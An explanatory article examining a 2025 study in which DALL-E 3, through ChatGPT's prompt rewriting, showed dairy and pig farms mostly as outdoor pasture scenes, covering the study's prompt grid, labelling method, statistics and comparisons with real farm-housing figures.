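# ChatGPT's romanticised pictures of factory farming: the study behind the 94% figure

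## The study, the image generator and factory farming

DALL-E 3 is the OpenAI model that generated ChatGPT's images until the spring of 2025. Three animal-welfare researchers asked it to show accurately what most dairy farms look like, and in 94% of the pictures they could classify, the cows were outdoors on pasture. The same request for pig farms produced outdoor scenes 91% of the time.

Most farm animals in rich countries live indoors, so the pictures badly misrepresented how they are kept. The 94% figure reached a wide public in November 2026, when IBTimes UK published *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes*, with a headline ending in "94% of the Time". By then the study was about twenty months old and ChatGPT was using other image models.

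### Factory farming and extensive farming

Factory farming means keeping many animals in little space, usually indoors, in cages, stalls or concrete-floored pens. Animal scientists more often call it "intensive livestock farming", as do the researchers.

For a dairy cow this commonly means a free-stall barn, a large hall with rows of bedded cubicles, where she can walk on a concrete floor and lie down in any empty cubicle. She eats by putting her head through a barrier of metal bars along the feed alley. On many farms the bars are headlocks, which close around her neck so that a worker or vet can handle her. In a tie-stall barn she has much less freedom, because a chain or strap at the neck holds her in one place, where she eats and lies down.

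A pig raised for meat typically lives in a group pen with metal railings and a slatted concrete floor that lets manure fall through. Workers often cut its tail to a stump in its first days of life (docking) because crowded, bored pigs bite each other's tails. A breeding sow may spend much of her pregnancy in a gestation crate, a metal stall too narrow for her to turn round in.

Extensive farming means keeping animals at low density, with room to graze or forage outdoors. Cows graze on pasture and walk to and from the milking parlour. Pigs root in the soil, wallow in mud when it is hot, and may well still have their curly tails.

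Many real farms fall somewhere in between. Some dairy herds graze in summer and spend the winter in a barn, and an outdoor yard can be packed with animals. The researchers sorted their pictures more simply, by whether the animals were indoors or outdoors, and a few of the outdoor pictures showed animals crowded together on the grass. The indoor scenes were tidier than many real barns. IBTimes UK noted that the animals in them were clean and healthy, and that the pigs had curly tails.

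### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image model produces a new picture from a written request, called a prompt. It learns which shapes, colours and settings tend to go with which words by training on a very large collection of captioned images.

DALL-E 3 and many of its contemporaries generate images by diffusion. During training, the developers add random speckle to images, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time over many steps, guided at each step by the prompt. If the prompt is "a dairy farm", the result resembles training images with similar captions. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, a study of how the earlier DALL-E 2 depicted old people, describes that model as passing the prompt through CLIP and unCLIP, two OpenAI models that connect language with images,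 and then through a separate diffusion model.

The model doesn't look up facts, such as how many cows graze, when it generates a picture. If a user asks for an accurate picture, the word "accurate" influences the result just as any other word in the prompt does. The starting speckle is also different every time, so one prompt can produce many different pictures, and a single picture proves very little. The researchers therefore generated 100 pictures for each wording and reported percentages.

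The images that developers leave out of the training data also affect what a model draws. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card*, the company's account of the model's risks and safeguards, reports that filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women, and that looser filters reduced the problem. A filter for violent images could similarly have removed pictures of barns and crates as depictions of cruelty, but the study gives good reason to doubt that this was the main cause of the romanticised farm pictures. When the researchers suppressed one later step in the system, 96% of the pig farm pictures showed animals indoors, so DALL-E 3 had evidently learned what an indoor pig farm looks like.

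When a user typed a short request into ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 expanded it into a longer description and passed that to the image model, DALL-E 3. According to the researchers, nobody told users about this step.

The arrangement suited people with no practice in writing prompts, but it gave them less control. *Ensuring Appropriate Representation in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Medical Imagery* describes the same trade-off in a comparison of DALL-E 3 with Midjourney, a rival image generator that users operate by typed commands. Whoever writes the text added between the user's request and the image model has a large influence on the picture. The researchers, who wanted pictures of psoriasis on a realistic range of skin tones, made use of this by building a custom version of ChatGPT that added their own standing instruction at that stage.

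The farm researchers didn't use the chat window. They used OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send a prompt to the company's servers and get a picture back. They could also record the rewritten prompt. Each API request is independent of earlier ones, whereas in a chat the earlier messages may affect the next picture. This makes the experiment cleaner, but a person in the middle of a conversation with ChatGPT might have got a somewhat different mix of farms.

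The rewriting also happened on the API. *Human asymmetries in AI art*, a study of where AI pictures place the person who performs an action, used the same API, and DALL-E 3 often changed the prompts even though the researchers had asked it, in wording OpenAI recommended, to use them unchanged. The researchers did not have this problem with FLUX.1, an image model they used through another company's API.

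The 94% figure comes only from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The farm researchers chose it because ChatGPT had become the AI system that most people turned to. They also tried Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is more popular with hobbyists and developers, in a pilot of 480 pictures, but it mostly produced close-ups of one to three animals that showed very little of the farm. They could not test Midjourney in bulk because they were unable to get API access.

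### The authors

Kehan Sheng, the lead author, was a doctoral candidate at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver whose work combined animal welfare science and data science. Her website lists earlier papers on lameness and dominance among dairy cows. Frank Tuyttens leads the farm animal welfare group at ILVO, an agricultural research institute in Flanders, and is a visiting professor at Ghent University. Marina von Keyserlingk is a professor at UBC and has co-led its Animal Welfare Program since 2002.

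Each of them added a short personal statement to the paper. Sheng writes that she grew up in urban China, eats animal products every day, and had her first direct contact with livestock farming as a student at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Tuyttens has been vegan for about eight years, which he connects with his growing concern about animal welfare and the environmental footprint of animal agriculture. Von Keyserlingk grew up on a beef cattle ranch in British Columbia, spent seven years in agribusiness before she became a professor, and says she works closely with farmers. They declare no competing interests. A Canadian public research council and fellowships funded their work. Sheng also discloses that she used Claude, a language model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to rephrase parts of the manuscript.

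Statements of this kind are common enough in AI fairness research to have been studied themselves. "Disclosure without Engagement", a review of them by Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, appears in the *List of accepted papers* for the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Here, the statements show that the three authors are not campaigners who share one view of meat and milk, although all three work professionally with farm animals and none claims to be indifferent to how the animals live. The pictures and analysis code are public, so sceptical readers can recount the cows themselves, which is a better check than relying on the statements.

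### From preprint to headline

*Replication Data for* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025), the UBC library's record of their pictures and data, gives 24 February 2025 as the date of issue. It also has an "available" date of 12 December 2024, which suggests that much of the work was complete by then. The paper went online in February 2025 as a preprint, a version that authors make public without waiting for a journal or conference to publish it, and a revised preprint followed in March.

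Sheng lists the paper, *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, under FAccT 2025. The conference ran in Athens from 23 to 26 June, according to Stanford AI Lab (2025). FAccT (2025) reported a record 812 full submissions, of which 218 were accepted. No journal article seems to have followed, but in computer science a conference paper is often the final version of a piece of work. ChatGPT had replaced DALL-E 3 as its default image model in April, before the conference opened.

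A later conference text would explain an oddity in the press coverage. IBTimes UK quotes the authors as writing, about OpenAI's rewriting step, "In the case of livestock farming, it has introduced more bias." The sentence is not in the main text of the March preprint, though the argument is. Two of the real-world figures differ as well:

| | March 2025 preprint | As IBTimes UK reports it |
|---|---|---|
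| US dairy cows | Fewer than 3% have access to pasture | Fewer than 3% of lactating cows are primarily kept on pasture |
| US pigs | 98–99% have no outdoor access | More than 99% of nursery and grower/finisher pigs have no outdoor access |

The newer pig figure leaves out breeding sows, because it covers only nursery pigs, which are just weaned, and grower/finisher pigs, which are older and being fattened for slaughter. The newer sentence about cows is a weaker claim than the older one, because a cow that spends an hour a day on grass has access to pasture but isn't primarily kept there. Both changes look like tightening done after review, though that is an inference from the wording. Neither affects the count of pictures.

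The abstract also exists in two versions. In the one accompanying the dataset, Sheng and colleagues wrote that the rewriting "conveyed disinformation" about how farm animals live. In the preprint version, they described the same effect more mildly, as a strong bias towards unrealistic farming practices.

Sentient, a news site about food and farming, covered the study on 19 October 2026 in *AI Images Can Obscure the Reality of Factory Farms* (Payne, 2026). IBTimes UK followed on 10 November and repeated Sheng's remark from Sentient's coverage that the rewriting was "erasing all the reality".

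The IBTimes headline is in the present tense and mentions neither dairy farms nor DALL-E 3, so someone who read only the headline would think the 94% figure applied to every kind of factory farm and to the version of ChatGPT in use that week. But the article calls DALL-E 3 the "former default" in its first sentence, gives a separate figure of 91% for pig farms, and says it is unclear whether the current ChatGPT draws farms the same way.

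*AI verdraait de werkelijkheid in de veehouderij* ("AI distorts reality in livestock farming"), a Joop opinion piece on the website of the Dutch broadcaster BNNVARA, reported that every system the researchers examined had answered a simple request for an American dairy farm with an idyllic scene and a grazing cow. However, the main experiment tested only one system.

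## What the 94% figure counts

The 94% comes from one batch of 100 pictures that DALL-E 3 generated from a single request about dairy farms. The researchers made 48 such batches, or 4,800 pictures, and the results varied widely. Some batches showed only cows on pasture, while IBTimes UK gives a figure of just 4% pasture for American dairy farms when the rewriting was suppressed.

### The 48 prompts

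Every prompt asked for a dairy farm or a pig farm, in one of three wordings. The basic prompt was "A dairy farm" and the typical prompt was "A typical dairy farm." The reality prompt was a full sentence asking for an image that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like". The pig prompts were the same with the animal changed.

Each wording came in four versions. One named no country, and the other three each named the country that the researchers identified as having the most dairy cows or pigs in North America, Europe or Oceania. These were the United States, Germany and New Zealand for dairy, and the United States, Spain and Australia for pigs.

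The researchers then used every prompt in two forms, once unchanged and once with a sentence from OpenAI's developer documentation that told the system not to add any detail. The added sentence was meant to stop GPT-4 from rewriting the prompt. This made 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 prompts, with 100 pictures for each.

Any two neighbouring batches in this grid differ in only one respect. If "A pig farm" gives different results with and without the anti-rewriting sentence, that sentence is the likely cause. The three wordings also range from a basic prompt with no guidance to prompts that make it progressively clearer that the user wants an ordinary working farm. If pasture had only been the default for vague requests, it should have become much rarer as the wording became more explicit.

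### Results with no country named

It became only slightly rarer. These are the shares of outdoor pictures when the prompt named no country and GPT-4 was free to rewrite it, with the researchers' 95% intervals for the reality prompts:

| Prompt | Dairy farms | Pig farms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 99% |
| Typical | 100% | 99% |
| Reality | 94% (88–98%) | 91% (84–96%) |

The headline used 94%, the lowest of the three dairy figures, though the highest was 100%. The 94% is still the better choice, because OpenAI could easily defend the results of the other two prompts. Someone who types "a dairy farm" may well want a cheerful picture for a birthday card, and a meadow is a reasonable thing to give them. That defence fails when the user asks for the reality of what most dairy farms look like.

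Asking for accuracy probably had some effect. The reality batch for dairy contained about six indoor pictures, and the typical batch contained none. If the two prompts were equivalent, all six would have landed in the reality batch by chance only a little over 1% of the time. The share of pig pictures set indoors also rose, from 1% to 9%. But a user who explicitly asked for realism still had to make about 16 requests, on average, to get one dairy barn.

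The study covers only dairy cows and pigs, so it has no percentage for factory-farmed animals in general. It leaves out beef cattle, turkeys, farmed fish and chickens, though chickens far outnumber cows and pigs. Hens come up only in two screenshots from March 2024, described by IBTimes UK, in which ChatGPT refused to draw battery cages. A refusal is not a romanticised picture, and the screenshots are not part of the count. There is also no natural way to combine the results for cows and pigs. A plain average of the two reality figures is 92.5%, and an average of all six figures in the table is about 97%, but neither describes what a user would have seen.

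### Sorting the pictures

To calculate the percentages, the researchers sorted the pictures into three categories. They first looked through all the pictures and noticed two common scenes, which became "outdoor" (cows on pasture or pigs in mud) and "indoor" (animals inside a building). The third category, "other", covered pictures that fitted neither, including irrelevant scenes and backgrounds too vague to identify. The categories fit the pictures fairly well because the researchers based them on the pictures, but this also means they did not set the categories in advance.

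GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse images as well as text, then did the first round of sorting. For each picture, it received written rules and had to return one category with a brief reason. The study's first author then checked every picture and its label, because models of this kind can produce made-up answers. She changed 4.8% of the labels, or about 230.

In about 96 of the corrected pictures, the animals stood in metal pens in the open air. GPT-4o had labelled these pictures "indoor", perhaps because of the railings, and the first author moved them to "other". She also moved about 55 pictures there because their backgrounds were too ambiguous. The researchers don't break down the remaining third of the corrections.

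After the corrections, 66.0% of the 4,800 pictures were outdoor, 25.6% were indoor and 8.4% were "other". The researchers excluded the roughly 400 "other" pictures from their percentages. Among the pictures they could classify, the outdoor share was therefore 66.0 ÷ (66.0 + 25.6), or 72%.

The 72% figure is far below 94%, but the two are compatible because the 72% covers the whole grid, and half of the grid's prompts include the anti-rewriting sentence. Indoor pictures were far more common in that half, and IBTimes UK puts them at 60% even for dairy farms. Three quarters of the pictures came from prompts that named a country, which could also shift the result.

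The 72% is an average over the whole grid, so it depends on how the researchers designed the grid. If they had made twice as many pictures with the anti-rewriting sentence, the figure would have been lower without any change in ChatGPT. Hardly any ordinary users would have added that sentence when asking for a picture of a farm, so the batches without it better show what those users got.

### What counts as outdoors

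GPT-4o's rules for dairy pictures made it easier for a picture to count as outdoor than indoor. A picture was outdoor if "at least one cow" was clearly standing, lying or grazing on grass, even if other cows were indoors. It was indoor only if all the visible cows were inside. A toy cow in a model landscape also counted.

The one-cow rule can only raise the outdoor share. If ten pictures each showed nine cows in a barn and one on the grass outside, all ten would count as outdoor pictures, although 90% of the cows would be indoors. The size of the effect depends on how many pictures showed cows both indoors and outdoors, which the researchers don't report.

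The rule may seldom have decided whether a picture counted as outdoor. *guest speaker sky sheng*, a blog post about a talk that the first author gave to a class, reproduces one rewritten version of the prompt behind the 94%. It describes Holstein cows grazing in a wide open field with a red barn towards the back, and workers milking the cows by machine, apparently in the same landscape. A picture that followed this description would be outdoor under any sensible rule, but one example can't show how the other 99 turned out.

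The rules for pigs were looser. A pig could be on grass, mud, dirt, straw or snow, and the rules didn't require any of these to be outside. A pig on straw bedding in a shed would therefore meet the definitions of both an outdoor and an indoor picture. If GPT-4o chose "outdoor" and the first author didn't change it, the picture added to the pastoral total. That can't have happened every time, because the researchers mention indoor pictures in which animals wander about in mud.

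Under the study's rules, a pig in a dirt yard counted as outdoor, but a cow in a dirt yard belonged in "other" because she was neither on grass nor in a building. Some large dairies in the dry western United States keep cows in open dirt lots. The rules therefore excluded pictures of one kind of intensive dairy farm but counted pictures of the equivalent pig farms as pastoral scenes, so although the 94% and 91% figures are similar, they measure slightly different things.

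The decision about outdoor metal pens also raised the outdoor share slightly, since it took about 96 pictures of confined animals out of the indoor group. If the first author had left them as indoor, the outdoor share of classifiable pictures across the whole experiment would have been 70.5% instead of 72%. If she had called them outdoor, because the animals were in the open air, it would have been just under 73%. Neither choice is obviously wrong. But the researchers wanted to know whether the pictures showed intensive farming, and a metal pen without a roof is a reasonable picture of that, so their sorting of these pictures exaggerated the effect a little.

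Most of these rules push the figure up, so a stricter count would be lower than 94%. The conclusion would probably still hold, because about 40 pictures in the reality batch would have to be mixed scenes or mistakes to bring its outdoor share down to even one half.

The "outdoor" category also recorded only where the animals were, so it included crowded herds as well as pretty meadows. It can't by itself support the word "romanticised" in the IBTimes UK headline, but a second analysis provides some support. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each picture, and the researchers looked for the most common two-word phrases both in these descriptions and in the rewritten prompts. For typical dairy and pig farms, these phrases included "lush green", "blue sky", "red barn" and "straw hat". This is good evidence of a storybook style, but nobody has counted how many of the outdoor pictures were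 romanticised.

### One human checker

When researchers sort material by eye, they usually have two people do it separately, then report how often the two agreed. They also correct for chance, because two people who sorted these pictures at random, but in the right proportions, would agree about half the time. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

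The researchers report no second human checker and no kappa, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The first author kept 95.2% of GPT-4o's labels, and with chance agreement at around 51%, kappa comes to (0.952 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.9. That would be very high agreement between two independent judges, but she could see GPT-4o's answer when she looked at each picture, and people tend to go along with a suggestion unless it is plainly wrong. She had also helped to design the study and presumably had some idea of what it would find. Sheng lists earlier work that used crowd-sourced data to rank lameness in cows, so she has shown how to include more people's judgements in a study.

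Having only one checker matters little for most of these pictures, because telling a sunny field from a concrete shed is much easier than judging whether a cow is lame. A second checker would have been most useful for the doubtful cases, such as the open-air pens and the pigs on straw.

### The margin of error

Because the starting speckle varies, another 100 pictures from the same prompt might well not have given exactly 94%. The interval of 88% to 98% is an estimate of how far this random variation could have shifted the result.

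The researchers calculated the range with a method called the bootstrap. It works like drawing slips of paper from a bag that holds 94 marked "pasture" and six marked "barn". Each slip is recorded and put back before the next draw. After 100 draws, the number of barns will usually be near six, but it might be three or ten. The researchers had a computer repeat this 10,000 times for each prompt and report the range that held the middle 95% of the results. With exactly six barns in the bag, that range is 2 to 11 barns, or 89% to 98% pasture.

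A textbook formula gives nearly the same range as the bootstrap. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* pictures is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 100), or 2.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 94% gives 89.3% to 98.7%. The bootstrap is the better method here because the formula assumes a symmetrical spread, and a share of 94% has more room to fall than to rise.

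A smaller batch gives a wider interval. In their pilot with Stable Diffusion, the researchers made only ten pictures per prompt. If nine of the ten had been outdoors, the same method would have given an interval of 70% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use. To halve the width of the interval around the 94%, they would have needed about 400 pictures for that prompt alone.

The published interval starts at 88%, a point lower than 100 classifiable pictures would give, so some of the pictures must have gone into "other". The catalogue entry for the dataset by Sheng and colleagues doesn't say how many. If the researchers removed those pictures before calculating the figures and rounded in the ordinary way, a batch with 93, 94 or 95 classifiable pictures, six of them indoor, would give the published 94% and its interval of 88% to 98%. The only other sizes that fit are 64 to 66, with four indoor,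 but then about a third of the batch would have been unclassifiable, four times the average for the experiment.

The batch behind the 94% figure therefore most likely contained 87 to 89 pictures of pasture, six of barns, and five to seven that were unclear. Even if every unclear picture had been a barn, at least 87 of the 100 would still have shown cows on grass. The interval for pigs also suggests that some pictures couldn't be classified, because 100 classifiable pictures would have given 85% to 96% rather than 84% to 96%. A recount of the public pictures would settle the exact numbers.

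The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when every picture in a batch shows the same thing. All 100 pictures for the basic dairy prompt showed pasture, so every resample would too, and the interval would have zero width. The researchers therefore report no uncertainty for that result. But if DALL-E 3 had a 2% chance of drawing a barn each time, the chance of 100 pastures in a row would still be 13% (0.98^100), so the perfect score could have been luck.

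If each picture had a 3% chance of showing a barn, the probability of no barns in the whole sample would be just under 5%, the conventional statistical cutoff for plausibility. Under the "rule of three", an event that hasn't happened in *n* tries could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. IBTimes UK wrote that the plain request produced grazing cows "every time", which was true of the sample, but "at least 97 times in 100" would be a safer forecast for the next user.

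All these intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't account for mistakes in sorting the pictures, later changes OpenAI might have made to the system, or other ways of wording the request. The researchers tried three wordings, and going from "typical" to the request for accuracy moved the dairy figure by six points, as much as the interval extends on one side. A user who asked for "an industrial dairy" or "the inside of a dairy barn" might have got very different pictures.

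### Pictures, farms and cows

The researchers put figures like the 94% beside the share of real cows that live on pasture, but they deliberately ran no statistical test on the difference. They point out that a picture shows one moment and can't capture seasonal grazing, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the size of the error.

The units also differ, because the percentage counts pictures, the reality prompt asked about farms, and housing statistics often count animals. A country could have 90 small dairy farms that each graze 50 cows and ten big ones that each keep 5,000 cows in barns. In that country, 92% of cows would live indoors, but a meadow would still be a correct answer to the question of what most dairy farms look like, because 90 of the 100 farms would have cows on grass.

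The prompt behind the 94% didn't name a country, and the researchers acknowledge that intensive farming is less common in developing countries other than China. The prompts that named a country therefore allow a fairer comparison with the housing figures. Still, the pictures show a big red barn with white trim and a herd of Holsteins, which doesn't look like a smallholding in India, so it's hard to defend DALL-E 3 by arguing that most of the world's dairy farms are small and that many of them have a cow outdoors.

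## How farm animals are actually housed

*The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) compares its AI-generated pictures with housing statistics for dairy cows in the United States, Germany and New Zealand, and for pigs in the United States, Spain and Australia. The statistics vary a good deal in quality and measure different things. Some count animals and others count farms, and some include only cows that live mainly on pasture while others include any cow that ever grazes. This last difference alone changes the figure for American dairy cows from under 3% to about 20%.

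### American dairy cows

The 3% figure for American cows comes from a review of research on how cows behave outdoors, *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* (Smid, Weary and von Keyserlingk, 2020). The review reports that pasture was the main housing system for fewer than 3% of US lactating cows in 2013, and that 19.9% had some access to it. IBTimes UK gives the figure correctly, counting only lactating cows kept primarily on pasture, but the preprint wrongly counts cows with any access. Von Keyserlingk co-wrote both the review and the preprint, so the preprint misquotes her own earlier work.

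Farmers stop milking a cow for some weeks before she calves again, and these "dry" cows get outside more than lactating cows. About 5% of dry cows lived mainly on pasture, and 34% had some access to it.

All these numbers come from the Dairy 2014 study by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). They are about thirteen years old, but USDA's *NAHMS Dairy Studies* page, last modified in August 2026, lists no newer study in the series. Smid and colleagues expected pasture access to decline further, because bigger herds graze less and big farms produce a growing share of the milk.

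The share of cows on pasture at an average moment is a better comparison for a set of pictures than either 3% or 20%, since a cow with access to pasture isn't on it all the time. Suppose that the 17% or so of cows with some access but another main home graze for half of each day, 20 weeks a year. (Twenty weeks is about the average for Canadian farms that graze their milking cows.) They would be on grass for about a fifth of the year (20/52 × 1/2), which adds roughly three percentage points to the 3%. About 6% of American milking cows would then be on pasture at an average moment. The half-day is a guess, but the share stays well below 20% unless these cows are out nearly all year.

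In the experiments that Smid and colleagues reviewed, cows that could choose between barn and field tended to go out at night and stay in on summer days, probably to avoid the sun. The blue-sky scenes that DALL-E 3 tended to produce are therefore set at hours when cows with that choice may well be inside.

Dairy cows that aren't on pasture may still be able to go outside. About 26% of American dairy cows lived in free-stall barns with access to an open lot, usually bare ground, and another 17% lived in open lots with or without a shed. So although fewer than 3% were on pasture, another 43% had outdoor access, and no more than about 57% can have been indoors all the time.

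### Counting farms instead of cows

The 94% figure comes from asking ChatGPT what most dairy *farms* look like. Smid and colleagues report that in 2017, 74% of American dairy farms had fewer than 100 cows, but 55% of the cows lived on farms with more than 1,000.

Small dairy farms graze more, so pasture looks more common when measured by share of farms than by share of cows. USDA's *Trends in Dairy Cattle Health and Management Practices in the United States* (2022) separates conventional farms from grazing farms, where the cows gather most of the forage themselves. In 2014, grazing farms were 6.7% of dairy farms but had only 1.7% of the cows. Their share of farms had risen from 3.1% in 2007, while their share of cows had not changed. Similarly, in a Canadian survey cited by Smid and colleagues, 29.1% of farms gave their milking cows access to pasture, but this covered only 18.6% of the cows.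 Only 9% of Canadian dairy farmers completed that survey, so its exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

If any time outdoors counts, American dairy farms come much closer to the pictures. According to USDA, only 21.2% of them gave their milking cows no outside access in summer in 2014. The rest let them out onto pasture, dirt or a concrete yard. USDA also found that 74.1% of dairy farms allowed pregnant heifers, young females expecting their first calf, on pasture. Someone driving past a typical American dairy farm in summer could easily see cattle on grass. The study counted a picture as pastoral if even one cow was on grass, so an accurate picture of that scene would have been in the same category as the storybook meadows.

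This defence of the default pictures is stronger than it may seem, and Sheng and colleagues don't address it. But it applies mainly to the young stock. Few people would accept a picture of a dairy farm that left out the cows being milked, and most American milking cows never graze. The user had also asked for the reality of these farms, and a picture of only the heifers' field leaves out where the milk is produced.

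### Germany and New Zealand

The German figure is the weakest of the three reference figures for dairy. Sheng and colleagues cite a fall in pasture access from 50% in 2012 to a projected 5% by 2025, and say they could find no current data. The projection comes from a 2013 report on grazing in north-west Europe, so the 5% is a twelve-year forecast rather than a measurement.

The forecast of pasture access for German dairy cows may have been too low. According to Smid and colleagues, estimates for 2019 put pasture access at 95–100% of dairy cows in Ireland and below 25% in Denmark, Poland and Greece, with most other European countries in between. If Germany was one of those in between, pasture access there was declining much more slowly than forecast. But nobody collects this information systematically across Europe, and the available estimates seldom include how many hours or days the cows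 spend outside.

Sheng and colleagues also write that cows in the global north "rarely have pasture access", which is true of the United States, Canada and parts of Europe but not of rich countries in general. In the Netherlands, 71% of dairy cows aged two and over had access to pasture in 2018. Swedish law requires at least six hours a day on pasture for 60 to 120 days a year, depending on the region. About 99% of Australian dairy farms provided pasture in 2016, and 89% kept their cows on it all year.

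The preprint gives a pasture access rate of 99% for New Zealand. Smid and colleagues write more cautiously that over 99% of New Zealand dairy farms are thought to provide pasture for at least part of the year, citing a personal communication from DairyNZ, an industry body. This figure is the share of farms that provide any pasture access, so it isn't comparable with the American 3%.

Even so, it is unlikely to mislead much. Around a quarter of New Zealand dairy farms have an "off-paddock" area, where cows can wait out bad weather, and 81% of those areas have no cover. Only about 5% of farms (25% × 19%) therefore have a covered one, so New Zealand dairy cows are rarely under a roof except at milking time.

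### The dairy pictures compared

When GPT-4 could rewrite the prompt, 90–100% of the dairy pictures were pastoral for every country and wording. The researchers could reliably suppress the rewriting only for the basic and typical prompts, so the table shows those two. The percentages are the share of classifiable pictures that show cows on pasture, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Country | With rewriting | Basic, rewriting suppressed | Typical, rewriting suppressed | Reference figure |
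|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90–100% | 4% (1–10%) | 10% (5–17%) | Under 3% of lactating cows mainly on pasture; 19.9% with some access (2013) |
| Germany | 90–100% | 6% (2–12%) | 15% (9–23%) | No current measurement; 5% access forecast for 2025 |
| New Zealand | 90–100% | 29% (21–39%) | 57% (47–67%) | Over 99% of farms with some access |

The default pictures were badly wrong for the United States and nearly right for New Zealand. Without rewriting, the American pictures came close to the truth about pasture, while 71% of the New Zealand pictures showed cows in barns that hardly exist there. Rewriting therefore made the pictures less accurate for the United States, more accurate for New Zealand, and probably less accurate for Germany, though it's hard to know by how much without a proper German figure.

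DALL-E 3 produced much the same meadow for every country, so its accurate pictures of New Zealand are little evidence that it can show how farming differs between countries.

The American pictures made without rewriting also look a little less accurate on closer inspection. Both intervals include the rough estimate of 6% for cows on pasture at an average moment, so the share showing pasture is about right. But the rest of the classifiable pictures, 96% and 90% of the total, showed cows exclusively indoors, while over two fifths of real American cows have an open lot. The sorting can explain only a small part of this. Pictures of cows in dirt lots belonged in "other", which the percentages exclude, but few pictures in the experiment ended up there. DALL-E 3 seems to have learned to show American dairy cows in barns, but largely not in the big dirt-lot dairies.

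Sheng and colleagues point out that the three countries come in the right order when the rewriting is suppressed, with the United States lowest and New Zealand highest. New Zealand's lead is solid, but the gap between the United States and Germany is uncertain because their intervals overlap heavily for both wordings. Pooling the two wordings gives about 7% pasture for the United States and 10.5% for Germany, a difference that chance could easily produce with 200 pictures of each.

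The model probably hadn't learned anything specific about New Zealand either. With rewriting suppressed and no country named, 40% of basic dairy pictures and 44% of typical ones showed pasture, an average of 42%. Adding "in New Zealand" to the prompt left the average almost unchanged at 43%, whereas adding "in the United States" or "in Germany" removed most of the pasture. The simplest explanation is that DALL-E 3 associated American and German dairy farming with barns and had no strong association for New Zealand, which therefore had the highest share of pasture pictures by default.

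### Pigs

The comparison is simpler for pigs because most of them live indoors in all three countries. Sheng and colleagues cite a 2012 USDA survey for their US figure of 98–99% without outdoor access. IBTimes UK's figure for growing pigs comes from USDA data of the same year. The Spanish figure, 94.9%, comes from a 2022 journal article about contact between livestock and wild animals on outdoor pig farms. The Australian figure, about 90%, comes from the website of RSPCA Australia, an animal welfare charity, and is neither official nor peer-reviewed.

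These are the shares of classifiable pictures that showed pigs indoors when the researchers suppressed the rewriting:

| Country | Basic prompt | Typical prompt | Reference figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% (89–98%) | 89% (82–94%) | 98–99% of pigs without outdoor access |
| Spain | 84% (76–90%) | 75% (66–83%) | 94.9% indoors |
| Australia | 76% (67–84%) | 65% (55–74%) | About 90% of pigs without outdoor access |

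Most pictures in every one of these batches correctly showed pigs indoors, but too many showed them outdoors. The error ranges from three or four percentage points for the basic American prompt to about 25 for the typical Australian one. The default pictures, with no country named, nearly always put pigs outdoors, which would be wrong for any of the three countries. The pig comparison includes no country like New Zealand, where pictures of some other farm animals in a field would be accurate.

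Prompts containing the word "typical" produced more outdoor scenes than the basic prompt in all six country comparisons, three for cows and three for pigs. If the word made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only about one time in 32. People who add "typical" presumably want something closer to the average farm, but it made only the New Zealand pictures more accurate and the others less so. One possible reason is that captions containing "typical" often belong to travel photographs and illustrations, but the study provides no evidence on this, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training data.

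### A dairy farm in no particular country

The 94% figure comes from a prompt that named no country, and there is no good reference figure for that prompt. Sheng and colleagues give no worldwide housing statistic. If "most dairy farms" means most of the dairy farms in the world, American farms are a very small share of the total. According to USDA, the United States had only about 58,000 dairy farms in 2012, down from 180,640 in 1991.

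The world's many smallholdings don't make a picture of a red barn and Holsteins accurate, but a free-stall barn with 1,000 cows would be just as unrepresentative. The best answer to the literal question might have been a picture of one or two thin cows on a rope beside a road. The study has no category for that, and an English-speaking user in Ohio would have been puzzled to receive it.

Most people who ask the question probably have in mind the sort of farm that produces their own milk. For an American user, it is therefore fair to compare the default pictures with the US figures, which they don't match. The same pictures would be roughly right for an Irish user.

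### What "indoors" leaves out

Indoor pictures can still be flattering. DALL-E 3's barns, for example, held clean animals with curly tails. The researchers studied only housing, so there is no percentage for healthy cows or intact tails to compare with the 94%.

In its 2007 dairy study, USDA found that cows in free-stall housing had better hygiene and fewer injuries to the hock, the large joint of the hind leg, but that this housing also had the highest percentage of lame cows of any type. USDA thought the concrete floors might have contributed. The clean cows in the pictures could therefore be accurate, but a herd with no lame cows would be unusual.

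Cows' health has not clearly improved since then either. The USDA recorded more cows with lameness and with clinical mastitis, a painful udder infection, in 2014 than in 1996, though some of that increase could be because farmers got better at spotting these problems. Over the same period, the share of cows that died each year rose from 3.8% to 5.6%, and a quarter of the cows that died in 2014 had been unable to stand.

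Tails are an easier test for pigs, because a docked tail is visible in a picture and a curly one is wrong for most intensive farms. An opinion piece in Joop says 99% of Dutch pigs have no tails, but gives no source. The picture study didn't include the Netherlands, but the figure suggests that a pen full of curly tails would look strange to a Dutch pig farmer.

Crowding also occurs in both categories, as in the packed outdoor herds. And a single picture can't show how an animal spends its day. In one study that Smid and colleagues describe, cows in a free-stall barn lay down for 12.3 hours a day and cows on pasture for 10.9. They suggest that the cows in barns may lie down longer because they are bored or to get off the concrete, so the longer rest doesn't necessarily mean they are more comfortable.

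## How ChatGPT rewrote the requests

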